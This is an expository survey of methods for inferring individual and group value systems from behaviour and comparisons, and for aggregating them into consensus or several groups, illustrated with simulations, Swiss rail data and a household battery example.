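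As with Anke's green contracts, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, since it makes all policies equally good. Other rewards look more informative but are just as arbitrary. Suppose a driver crosses a village on her way to work. An observer could add 5 to her reward for entering the village and subtract 5 for leaving it. Every route through the village gains and loses the same amount, so her best route stays the same, and her driving can't show whether she enjoys arriving there. In general, for any function h that gives a number to each state, the reward

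r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r(s, a) alone. Here β is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The difference matters when the surroundings change. Suppose the council closes the road into the village, and the turn that used to lead there now leads around it. An agent with the altered reward still gains 5 for taking the turn, but it no longer loses 5 for leaving the village because it never enters. It may send the driver on a detour to collect a bonus she never cared about.

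Rawat and Rust describe two ways to narrow down the possible rewards. One is to watch the person in a second environment where actions have sufficiently different consequences. If the observer also knows how she turns rewards into choices, this identifies the reward up to a constant. The other is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. For example, Anke's agent could assume that leaving the battery alone has a reward of zero. But if she likes having a full battery in case of a power cut, that assumption will distort every other reward the agent infers.

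Maximum entropy methods handle the ambiguity by choosing the most random policy that matches the observed totals, which avoids inferring more from the behaviour than the data require. They assume that people take better options more often, though not always. One such method, trained on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. A later project used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

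These successes are in prediction and recommendation. The reward may combine traffic, hills, safety and scenery without showing which of them serve which value. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Here a person and a machine play a game in which both do well if the machine satisfies the person's reward, which only she knows. She can teach as well as demonstrate, so the machine may learn to behave as she wants. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that it learns her values only implicitly. If Anke's agent learned this way not to sell at noon, it could not tell her whether it was protecting her independence or her savings. It would also have no explicit weighting of her values to adjust if she later decided that money mattered more.

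### Learning from comparisons

Another weakness of demonstrations is that they mostly show a person's favourite option. If Anke always stores her power at noon, her behaviour shows little about whether she would rather use it or sell it if the battery were full. Preference-based reinforcement learning addresses this by having people compare pairs of trajectories, including mediocre ones.

The usual way to connect comparisons to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the probability that someone prefers τ to another trajectory τ′ is

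p = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))

For the driver who chooses between a city route and a highway, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and the highway scores −2.1. The probability of preferring the city route on efficiency alone is 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.122), or about 0.57. On sustainability, the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, and the probability falls to 0.31. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

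It may seem enough to learn which of two options serves a value better, but this leaves the distances between options open. In their study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with three options and two values. Someone ranks the options A, B, C overall. Here are two groundings that put the options in the same order on each value:

| Option | Grounding 1 | Grounding 2 |
|---|---|---|
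| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the person's ranking. With the second, C's scores are a weighted average of A's and B's, so its total always lies between theirs and no weights can put it last. An agent that learned the second grounding would judge the person inconsistent, although the mismatch came from the distances the agent chose.

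### First the grounding, then the weights

The method for single agents deals with this by requiring the size of each difference. For each value, it collects pairs of trajectories, each pair labelled with a number y between 0 and 1 that shows how much better one trajectory serves the value than the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculate y with the Bradley-Terry formula but treat it as a degree rather than a probability. In the driver's case, a y of 0.57 means the city route is slightly more efficient.

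A neural network then gives a score to every action in every state. The algorithm adds up the scores along both trajectories, calculates p from the totals, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair is smallest when p equals y. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned total for each of them differs from the true one only by a constant. Each value may have its own constant, but this is harmless because every trajectory gets the same addition and their weighted order stays the same.

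Nobody can say that one route is 0.57 more efficient than another, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula. The length of the scale then affects y. Ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5 give a y of 0.73, while the same opinion expressed as 8 and 6 out of 10 gives 0.88. Rating comfort out of 5 and cost out of 10 will therefore make differences in cost look larger, and the weights will have to compensate.

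Once the grounding is ready, the algorithm keeps it fixed and learns the weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state. It then compares these counts with the real person's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

How precisely this identifies the weights depends on how the person chooses. Suppose the driver takes the highway on 60% of her trips, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the weighted totals. The only weights that fit are then about 0.36 for efficiency and 0.64 for sustainability. But if she always takes the route with the higher total, and that is always the highway, her weight for efficiency could be anything from 0 to 0.72. Her inconsistency in the first case would help the agent, because it shows how close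 she considers the two routes to be.

### The simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated fire in a high-rise building. The firefighter has seven actions and can be in 1,200 states, which depend on things like the intensity of the fire and the number of people inside. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. A set of rules written in advance provides the true grounding. Some of its scores are:

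| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people who are still inside | 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire without equipment ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Find out more when knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The rule for evacuation seems to contain a mistake. According to the description, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But knowledge is 0 when poor and 1 when good, so the formula lowers the score of a well-informed firefighter. This doesn't affect the test, which measures whether the algorithm can recover the rules, whatever they are. The mistake does show that a grounding written by hand can easily be wrong, and that an algorithm can score well by reproducing the error.

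For each value, the algorithm trained on 10,000 pairs of trajectories, each 50 actions long. The researchers compared the learned grounding with the true one on 1,000 new pairs, using six sets of weights. The two groundings gave the same result (one trajectory better, or both about equal) in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases.

The algorithm estimated the weights almost exactly. For a simulated firefighter with weights of 0.4 for professionalism and 0.6 for proximity, for example, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601. With the learned grounding and learned weights together, it predicted the firefighters' preferences in over 99% of comparisons. The researchers compared the results with the true grounding and the true policies, but not with another algorithm. They also repeated the weight estimation with the true grounding and found that errors in the learned grounding had made the estimates very little worse.

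### Routes through Shanghai

The second test used 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Simulated drivers chose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The true scores for these values depended respectively on fuel use, a measure of discomfort that was higher on faster roads, and travel time. Because the neural network received these three quantities directly, it learned the grounding almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons per value, and agreed with the true grounding on all the test pairs.

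The learned weights also reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Yet several sets of weights were clearly wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences between random routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
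| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the algorithm gives it a weight of 0.148. It also makes efficiency look only slightly more important to him than comfort, when it is actually twice as important. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute these errors to the correlation between values. Roads that save time often save fuel too, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. The algorithm can therefore move weight from one value to the other without changing the route.

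Another probable factor is that the drivers always take the best route, while the simulated firefighters choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. Always choosing the best route only limits the weights to a range, as with the driver who never leaves the highway, and correlated values make that range wider.

These errors are harmless if the agent only chooses routes on the same roads in the same car. They would matter if the driver bought an electric car, because energy use would then depend on speed in a different way. They would also matter if the agent reported his values to someone else, who would read that he cares about the environment. Anke's agent could make a similar mistake if her power were cheapest at noon, when the sun is out, and she always charged the battery then. It couldn't tell thrift from concern for the climate. A cheap night tariff would help, because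 cheap power and solar power would then come at different times.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the same idea to separate what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. Someone who always works with the same partner may help because she likes the task or because she likes the partner. The paper finds that placing agents in different groups makes it possible to tell these motives apart reliably. An autonomous agent that can't change the situation can instead ask the person to compare two imaginary options that separate the values, such as a slow route that saves fuel and a fast one that wastes it.

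### Asking about plans the agent might carry out

An agent can also learn the weights by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer, both overall and on each value. In their work on preference-based multi-objective learning, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, with 15 simulated people who had five different sets of weights between them. Each person said only which trajectory was better, or that the two were equal. One version of the algorithm learned from a fixed set of comparisons, while another also tried out policies during training and asked the simulated people about the results. They compared both versions with an existing algorithm, PbMORL.

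| Method | Overall preferences predicted | Professionalism comparisons predicted | Proximity comparisons predicted | Quality of the learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 35.4 |
| Fixed comparisons and new questions | 96.8% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 39.0 |
| Training with the true rewards | – | – | – | 40.5 |

The last column gives the hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied the policies' compromises between the two values are. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PbMORL, which was not designed to estimate individual people's weights, so the researchers had to add a step for that.

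The most useful result is in the top row, where the algorithm with fixed comparisons predicted more than nine in ten preferences but produced useless policies. This is probably because an agent looking for the highest reward will find the few actions that are mistakenly scored far too high, even if most scores are about right. Anke's agent should therefore show her a plan for the battery before carrying it out, rather than rely on her opinions of last year's plans.

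### What the simulations leave open

All the people in these experiments are simulated. The researchers gave them a grounding and a set of weights, and made them choose by the same kind of weighted sum that the algorithms assume. In the larger firefighter simulation, the algorithm also calculated behaviour with the same procedure that had produced the firefighters' behaviour. When it estimated weights, the researchers calculated how often each action occurred directly from the true policies, instead of from a limited number of demonstrations. The results show that the method can recover values when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful, but not that real people have values of this form.

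The closest test with real people is in the study of societies, which fitted several models to the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers. Each traveller chose between two connections nine times, and each choice was a single decision rather than part of a sequence. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

| Model, with one set of weights at most | Choices reproduced | Agreement with the intended meaning of the values |
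|---|---|---|
| Network with no values | 96% | About 50% or lower |
| Values whose meaning could drift to fit the choices | 90% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
| Grounding and weights learned together, with priority to the grounding | 81% | 100% |
| Grounding learned first and then fixed | 75% | 100% |

These figures appear to be for the same choices that the models trained on, so the first network may have memorised some of them. Even so, judging by the table, keeping the values meaningful seems to make predictions less accurate. A model in which "time" agrees with actual travel time in only 64% of comparisons predicts choices better, but its weight for time efficiency no longer has much to do with time. Letting travellers have different weights recovers only part of the lost accuracy, since three sets of weights reproduced 85% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude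 that the travellers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values.

The 81% model also gave almost all the weight to comfort, but this doesn't mean that Swiss travellers ignore time and money. The researchers counted a connection as more comfortable if it ran more often and had fewer changes. When it was better on only one of these, which happened in 28% of cases, the model could set the comfort score freely. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it set these scores to fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" stood for whatever time and money could not explain.

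Nobody asked the travellers which connection was more comfortable, so the study doesn't show whether people can compare options on one value at a time. They may find it difficult, since someone who dislikes a solar field may call it ugly, expensive and unfair, like the friend who gave the private car top marks on every value. If people's overall opinions influence their answers about single values, the grounding already contains their priorities, and the weights learned from it mean little. An agent could check for this by including pairs in which one option is obviously cheaper and the other obviously greener. A person who picks the same option as both cheaper and greener is probably not separating the two values.

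The assumption of a shared grounding is easier to test. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure coherence, the share of people's individual comparisons that the common grounding reproduces. Low coherence would show that people understand a value differently. In the simulations, everyone was given the same grounding, so high coherence there isn't evidence that real people agree. Anke's agent could avoid the assumption by learning the grounding from her alone, but it would need many answers. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 comparisons in the firefighter test would take about 28 hours for each value. If a value depends linearly on three known features, four well-chosen trajectories are enough in theory, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. A practical compromise would be to learn a grounding from many households and then ask Anke about a few dozen pairs to see where she disagrees with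 it.

The method also assumes that people act on the listed values and consider other things only to break ties. It can allow for some norms, because the model of the environment can include the chance that someone notices a violation and punishes it. But it cannot represent a person's feeling that they ought to return a favour. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to real people in an online game, where they made soup and could share their onions. The learned reward for sharing was higher for Latino participants than for White participants, which matched how they played. However, people who had received help from a computer-controlled player in one round shared more in the next. A model with a single reward for altruism would treat this extra sharing as generosity, though part of it may have been gratitude or a sense of obligation.

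Finally, the method uses the same weights everywhere and adds up scores over time. Fixed weights can't describe a driver who cares about speed on the open road but about pollution in town. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for each context, which would keep the results readable. Adding up scores over time is a problem even with a single value. Suppose Anke's agent shares her spare power between two neighbours. Whether it treats them fairly depends on how much each has received over the month, which an hourly score can't capture unless the state includes a record of past deliveries to each neighbour.

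## Representing a group: one shared ranking or several

Suppose the five households in Anke's street buy a battery together and let one agent run it. The agent has estimated how much weight each household gives to safety, which here means keeping power for a blackout instead of selling it. Two households each give it 0.2, Anke gives it 0.3, Jelle gives it 0.4, and Tjitske, who has an oxygen machine at home, gives it 0.9. Since there is only one battery, the agent needs either a single weight for the whole street or a way to choose between several.

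### Finding the nearest consensus

One approach is to look for the weight that is closest to everyone's. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a method for this, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, developed it further. For a single value, the consensus c is the number that makes this total as small as possible:

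total distance = (s₁ × |x₁ − c|ᵖ + … + sₙ × |xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁ is the first member's weight and s₁ is that member's influence. If all members count equally, each has an influence of 1. The exponent p controls how much large distances matter. One household at a distance of 0.6 counts as much as six households at a distance of 0.1 when p is 1, and as much as 36 when p is 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest distance counts.

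| Exponent p | Consensus | Tjitske's distance from it | Consensus if she reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 (the mean) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Infinity (midpoint of the lowest and highest) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Following earlier work on collective decisions, Lera-Leri and colleagues call the solution for p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement and so suits the majority. They call the solution for infinite p egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from the consensus.

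Both labels assume that a household's loss depends only on this distance. Tjitske's 0.6 endangers her health, while a neighbour who would rather sell the power loses a few euros. No exponent can account for this difference in harm, because the weights contain no information about it. The households could give Tjitske more influence by raising her s, or forbid the agent to let the battery fall below a certain level.

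For a whole value system, the method adds up the distances for all the values. For the grounding, it separately adds up the distances for every entry in each person's table of alignment scores. The consensus weights may need adjusting, because they don't always sum to one. For example, if three people each give 0.6 to a different value and 0.2 to the other two, the median for every value is 0.2, and the weights sum to 0.6.

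### Exaggerating to move the result

Tjitske can gain from claiming a weight of 1.0 if the agent uses the mean or the midpoint, but not if it uses the median. Other households may gain even more. Jelle, for example, wants 0.4 and thinks the midpoint of 0.55 is too high. If he reports 0 instead, the midpoint falls to 0.45. If Tjitske then reports 1.0, the midpoint stays at 0.5 whatever the street wants. Under the median, Jelle can change the result only by reporting less than 0.3, which moves the median further from the 0.4 he wants.

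*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for groups that answer a list of yes-or-no questions. If the rule for combining answers makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, or minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied members, a member can sometimes get a better outcome by answering dishonestly.

The two aims can also conflict. In an example from Botan and colleagues, one outcome differs from one member's answers on one question and from the other member's on three. A second outcome differs from each member's answers on four. A rule that minimises the gap between members has to choose the second outcome, although both members like it less. Botan and colleagues think this may suit a kindergarten teacher who is choosing toys and mainly wants to avoid envy, but it seems a poor way to run a battery.

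An agent that infers weights from behaviour is harder to fool than one that asks people for them. To fake a weight of 0, Jelle would have to run his own house for months as if blackouts didn't matter. People can adjust their stated reasons much more easily, and they have more incentive to do so once they know how the agent combines those reasons.

### A single value system for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on data for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values they called religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of its people who considered religion important in their lives, and everyone else counted towards permissiveness. The table shows the consensus weight for religiosity.

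| Exponent p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first for Europe if the exponent p is 1 or 2, and religiosity ranks first if p is 3 or more. The data are the same in every row, so the choice of p determines which value ranks first. When p is infinite, the result is the midpoint between Czechia, at 0.22, and Georgia, at 0.94. The other 32 countries' scores could change without affecting it, as long as they stayed between these two. Population has no effect either, because the influence terms drop out of the formula.

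The consensus grounding also shifted. It was based on questions about whether divorce can be justified and whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, with scores from −1 to 1. With p = 1, the score of same-sex parenthood for religiosity was −0.288 when countries were weighted equally and 0.007 when they were weighted by population.

These scores are a strange grounding because they show how religious people feel about divorce, not how far divorce serves religiosity. It is also doubtful that everyone who finds religion unimportant supports permissiveness, since an atheist can disapprove of divorce. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they meant to illustrate the method, not to analyse European values. The example does this well, because it shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

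They advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus for each exponent lies from the two extremes. In the European data, the halfway point was between 2 and 3, and above 7 the results were practically egalitarian. In the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey, the halfway point was near 3, but the grounding became practically egalitarian only above 15. An exponent of 10 is therefore practically egalitarian for the European data but not quite for the energy survey. A council that sees the resulting rankings before choosing the exponent could pick the one that favours its own plans. The council would do better to agree beforehand on how much the furthest members should count, and then use the plot to find an exponent that fits.

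### When people mean different things

A further problem in the energy survey was that the combined ranking changed with p. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the estimated value systems of 795 residents. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and landscape tied for first place, and the other three values tied behind them. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness alone came first, with an average position of 2.14, followed by landscape at 2.53. At p = ∞, all five values tied at position 3, because each was ranked first by at least one resident and last by another.

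Aggregation worked worse for the groundings, which were tables of ones and zeros showing which values were relevant to which policies for each resident. No value was relevant to any policy for more than half of the residents, so the median table contained only zeros. The midpoint table contained 0.5 in every cell, because every cell was 1 for at least one resident and 0 for another. Only the mean table was informative. It showed, for example, that for 45.2% of residents, leadership was relevant to the policy of the municipality taking the lead.

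Even an informative average may not be a fair summary of anyone's view. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) imagine two people who both rank security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. Suppose both give security a weight of 0.8, and one scores gun ownership at 1 for security while the other scores it at −1. The consensus keeps the weight of 0.8, but the average score is 0. Security is then the group's top value but has no influence on its gun policy, which depends entirely on the values that share the remaining 0.2 of the weight.

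Abia and colleagues conclude that combining personal interpretations is suitable only when the interpretations differ slightly. They also suggest comparing decisions instead of weights, so that the best consensus is the one that leads to decisions closest to those that follow from each person's own value system. This would at least reveal the problem in the gun example, because any decision based on the consensus would contradict one of the two people.

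### Splitting the group

If the people in a group want quite different things, several value systems may represent the group more accurately than one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the value system of a society as one shared grounding, a few sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one set. They judge the result by three measures, each between 0 and 1.

The first is coherence, which tests whether people share the grounding. Representativeness is the share of a person's overall choices that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the value systems of the two most similar groups disagree. The name is a little misleading, since it measures how different the groups are, but aiming for a high score discourages needless groups. Two groups that always agree have a conciseness of 0 and might as well be merged.

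Coherence takes priority, so that the weights refer to the values people think they refer to. The algorithm then looks for the highest value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Suppose the value systems of two groups disagree on 30% of choices, and they get 20% of their own members' choices wrong. The index is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Adding a third group might reduce the errors to 18%, but if its value system disagreed with one of the others on only 9% of choices, the index would fall to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

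The algorithm starts with random weights and a random grounding, then alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the value system that reproduces most of their choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups better while pushing the two most similar groups apart. Because this procedure can get stuck in a mediocre solution, the algorithm keeps several candidate solutions and occasionally alters one at random, for example by removing a group or moving people into a new one.

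### Three kinds of Swiss traveller

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on the 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each made nine choices. A single value system, based almost entirely on comfort, reproduced 80.7% of the choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups raised this to 84.5%. The table shows averages over ten runs of the algorithm.

| Travellers in group | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced | Who they were |
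|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% | Close to average, but only 6% on business |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% on business, with incomes 10% above average |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% | 16% shopping, with incomes 9% below average and fewer cars |

In the whole sample, 9% were travelling on business and 8% were going shopping. The algorithm had no information about incomes or trip purpose, so it is encouraging that the groups fit the expectation that business travellers hurry and people with less money look for cheaper tickets. The evidence is stronger for the business travellers. In a group of 88, 23% is about 20 business travellers, compared with the 8 expected from the overall average. In a group of 38, 16% is only about six shoppers, compared with an expected three. The pattern appeared in all the runs, but every run used the same travellers.

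The groups also reveal differences that a single value system hides. About one in ten passengers seemed to care about little other than fares, but a railway that relied on the single system would conclude that its passengers did not care about fares at all.

Still, the gain in accuracy is modest. The increase from 80.7% to 84.5% is about one more correct choice in every 27, or one for every three travellers. Some increase is likely even if the groups are meaningless, because the algorithm can assign each person to whichever group best fits their nine choices. Nobody seems to have checked whether the groups predict choices that weren't used to form them.

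The study also can't show how many kinds of traveller there are. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried maximums from 2 to 12 groups, and the algorithm always used the maximum. They attribute this to the assignment step, which puts each person in the best-fitting group without checking whether that group is worth having. Their index was best with two groups, but they preferred three because two reproduced only 81.5% of the choices, barely more than a single group did.

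The researchers built the value labels from the attributes of the connections, so the perfect coherence in this study shows that the network learned their rules, but not that 388 people agree about what comfort means. The comfort group is the hardest to interpret, because the model could set some of the comfort scores to fit people's choices.

### Groups with policies of their own

An agent that runs a battery needs more than a set of weights for each group, because each decision affects later ones. In their 2026 work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to such decisions. Their algorithm learns a reward for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a policy for acting on those weights. Training requires people to answer questions only about their own priorities and their understanding of each value, whereas PbMORL, an existing algorithm, requires answers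 for any possible set of weights.

The firefighter simulation had 15 people and five value systems. The new algorithm could use up to ten groups, but it found four in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two. PbMORL typically found only two groups. The new algorithm's result is an improvement on the Swiss study, where the number of groups equalled the maximum.

In the other, harder simulation, a car had to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). The 28 simulated people had 14 different value systems. The algorithm could use up to 15 groups and found between four and six. The table shows how well each method predicted comparisons it had not trained on.

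| Method | Overall preferences | Achievement | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 77.1% | 77.5% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PbMORL | 89.0% | 88.4% | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| Fixed comparisons and new questions | 90.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 74.8% |

About five groups were enough to predict nine in ten preferences of people with 14 different value systems, which suggests that many of the 14 were nearly the same in practice. The grounding was less accurate, and even the best method misjudged a quarter of the comparisons about comfort. A group's weight for "comfort" therefore partly refers to something else, although the overall predictions are good.

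In the firefighter simulation, just under half of the groups' policies were among the best possible compromises between the values, meaning that no policy could do better on one value without doing worse on another. The other policies came close.

The groups were also less distinct than the Swiss ones. In both simulations, the two most similar groups disagreed on fewer than 5% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the Swiss travellers. Some groups with different preferences even had the same policy. If two groups of households want the battery to do the same thing every hour, there is little reason to distinguish them, even if their weights look very different. Because all the people were simulated, the results are also weak evidence of how many groups a real village would need.

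### Agreements with a limit on concessions

In the methods so far, a central program collects everyone's value systems and assigns each person to a group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let the agents form groups themselves. Each agent starts with its principal's weights and alignment scores, and two limits on how far it will concede, one for the weights and one for the scores.

Two agents form a link if their value systems differ by less than both of their limits. In each round, every agent moves towards the agents it is linked to, while its principal's original value system pulls it back. It then drops links to agents that have become too different and may form new ones. The pull of the original value system weakens over time, so agents linked directly or indirectly eventually settle on the same value system and become a group. If an agent finds no other agent close enough, its principal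 keeps their own value system.

Agents resist change most on the values that matter most to their principals. If someone's alignment score for a value is a, and the value has weight w, then moving the score to b costs them

((b − a) / (1 − w))²

In the example of the four friends choosing how to travel, the second and third friends both score the private car at 3 for safety, but the second gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the third 0.3. Raising the score to 4 carries a penalty of 6.25 for the second friend and only 2.04 for the third. The fourth friend scores the car at 1 and gives safety a weight of 0.4. If the third and fourth friends formed a group, their agreed score would be 1.85, which is slightly closer to the fourth friend's score than the plain average of 2 is.

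Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the energy survey and the European data. They set the limits at the quartiles and maximum of the differences between all pairs of participants.

| Limit on concessions | Groups among 876 residents | Groups among European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the differences | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | Not needed |

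With the median limit, Europe split into two groups. The mostly eastern group, which included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and the mostly western group leaned towards permissiveness. The consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues lies between the two, where there are few countries. In the energy survey, the eight groups wanted very different things. Becoming a major energy supplier ranked first among the six policies under one group's value system and last under another's.

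The strictest limit produced one large group and many tiny ones, often with only one resident. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the eight groups, whose members were nearly as satisfied as those of the 45 groups. They found that their groups matched people's own value systems more closely than a single consensus did. But they measured satisfaction with the same formula that their method minimises, and smaller groups nearly always score better on it. If every resident formed a group of one, satisfaction would be perfect, but the council would still have a separate value system for each resident.

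The limits are supposed to express how far people are willing to concede, but the researchers calculated them from the data without asking the residents, and gave everyone in a trial the same limits. In reality, Tjitske might refuse any concession on safety while Anke might not much mind making one. Asking people would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent that claims to be inflexible can wait for the others to come closer.

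The limits may also fail to protect some members. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues want every group's value system to stay within each member's limits, but their update rule compares two agents' current positions with each other, not with where each agent started. In a long chain of people who each differ slightly from the next, someone at the end could apparently move further from her original values than she had agreed to. A final check against each person's original value system would catch this and let her leave the group.

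With decentralised methods, people also don't have to send their values to a central server. The experiments did not test this advantage, because every agent could find every other agent in the network.

### When the groups want different things

Representing a group with several value systems describes its disagreements without settling them, which is sometimes enough. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if each area had a large majority from one group. A railway can likewise sell cheap slow tickets and expensive fast ones. But the solar field outside Anke's village will either be built or not, so the council still needs a rule for choosing between groups.

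In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people which of three plans was the best compromise between three equally sized groups. In one scenario, the plans cut the cost of a medical visit by different amounts.

| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

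Adding up the benefits favours plan two, which does almost nothing for group A. Multiplying them favours plan three, because a very small benefit to any one group makes the whole product small. When the two rules favoured different plans, participants strongly preferred the one with the highest product. Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to helping only the worst-off. People seem to want a compromise that leaves no group with almost nothing but doesn't let one group decide everything.

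However, a council can't simply multiply the scores that its groups' value systems give each option, because the product depends on where zero is. If 100 were added to every number in the table, plan two would have the highest product. Dollars saved have a natural zero, but learned alignment scores usually don't, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the choices they predict. The council would first have to agree on a baseline, such as what each group would get if nothing were built.

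Someone also has to choose the rule, the number of groups and the baseline. These choices can determine the outcome as much as the residents' values do, as the European example shows. The elected council should make them, rather than whoever set up the software, because the council has to answer for them.

### Asking which value is wiser

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed the moral graph, a way to combine people's values without averaging them or dividing people into groups, in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* A language model interviews each participant about what matters in a situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and turns the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then see pairs of these values and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other in that situation would have become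 wiser. Each judgment that people broadly share becomes an arrow in the graph, and the values that most arrows lead towards guide the system's behaviour in that situation.

In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% of participants thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top.

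That could not happen with a median. In Anke's street, four households might give safety a low weight because they had never thought about oxygen machines. If asked whether it is wiser to keep a reserve when a neighbour's health depends on it, they might well say yes, although their own behaviour would not have shown it. The graph can therefore include a concern that one person has and others respect.

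It also has weaknesses that the other methods lack. The participants still decide what counts as wise, and a majority may regard a minority's value as something that people grow out of. This could easily happen with turbines near the churchyard. The graph shows which value is wiser in a situation but not how much more it should count, so an agent that has to trade safety against income must get the weights elsewhere. The graph does not predict what people will choose either, so it is a poor substitute for estimated value systems in an agent that acts for one person.

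### Who is missing from the result

A single consensus ranking is easy to explain and act on, and it is reasonable when members differ only in degree. The mean or median then describes most of them fairly well, and the choice between the two matters little. A single ranking is risky when members fall into separate camps, because the average may match nobody's views, and when a small minority has an unusually strong concern.

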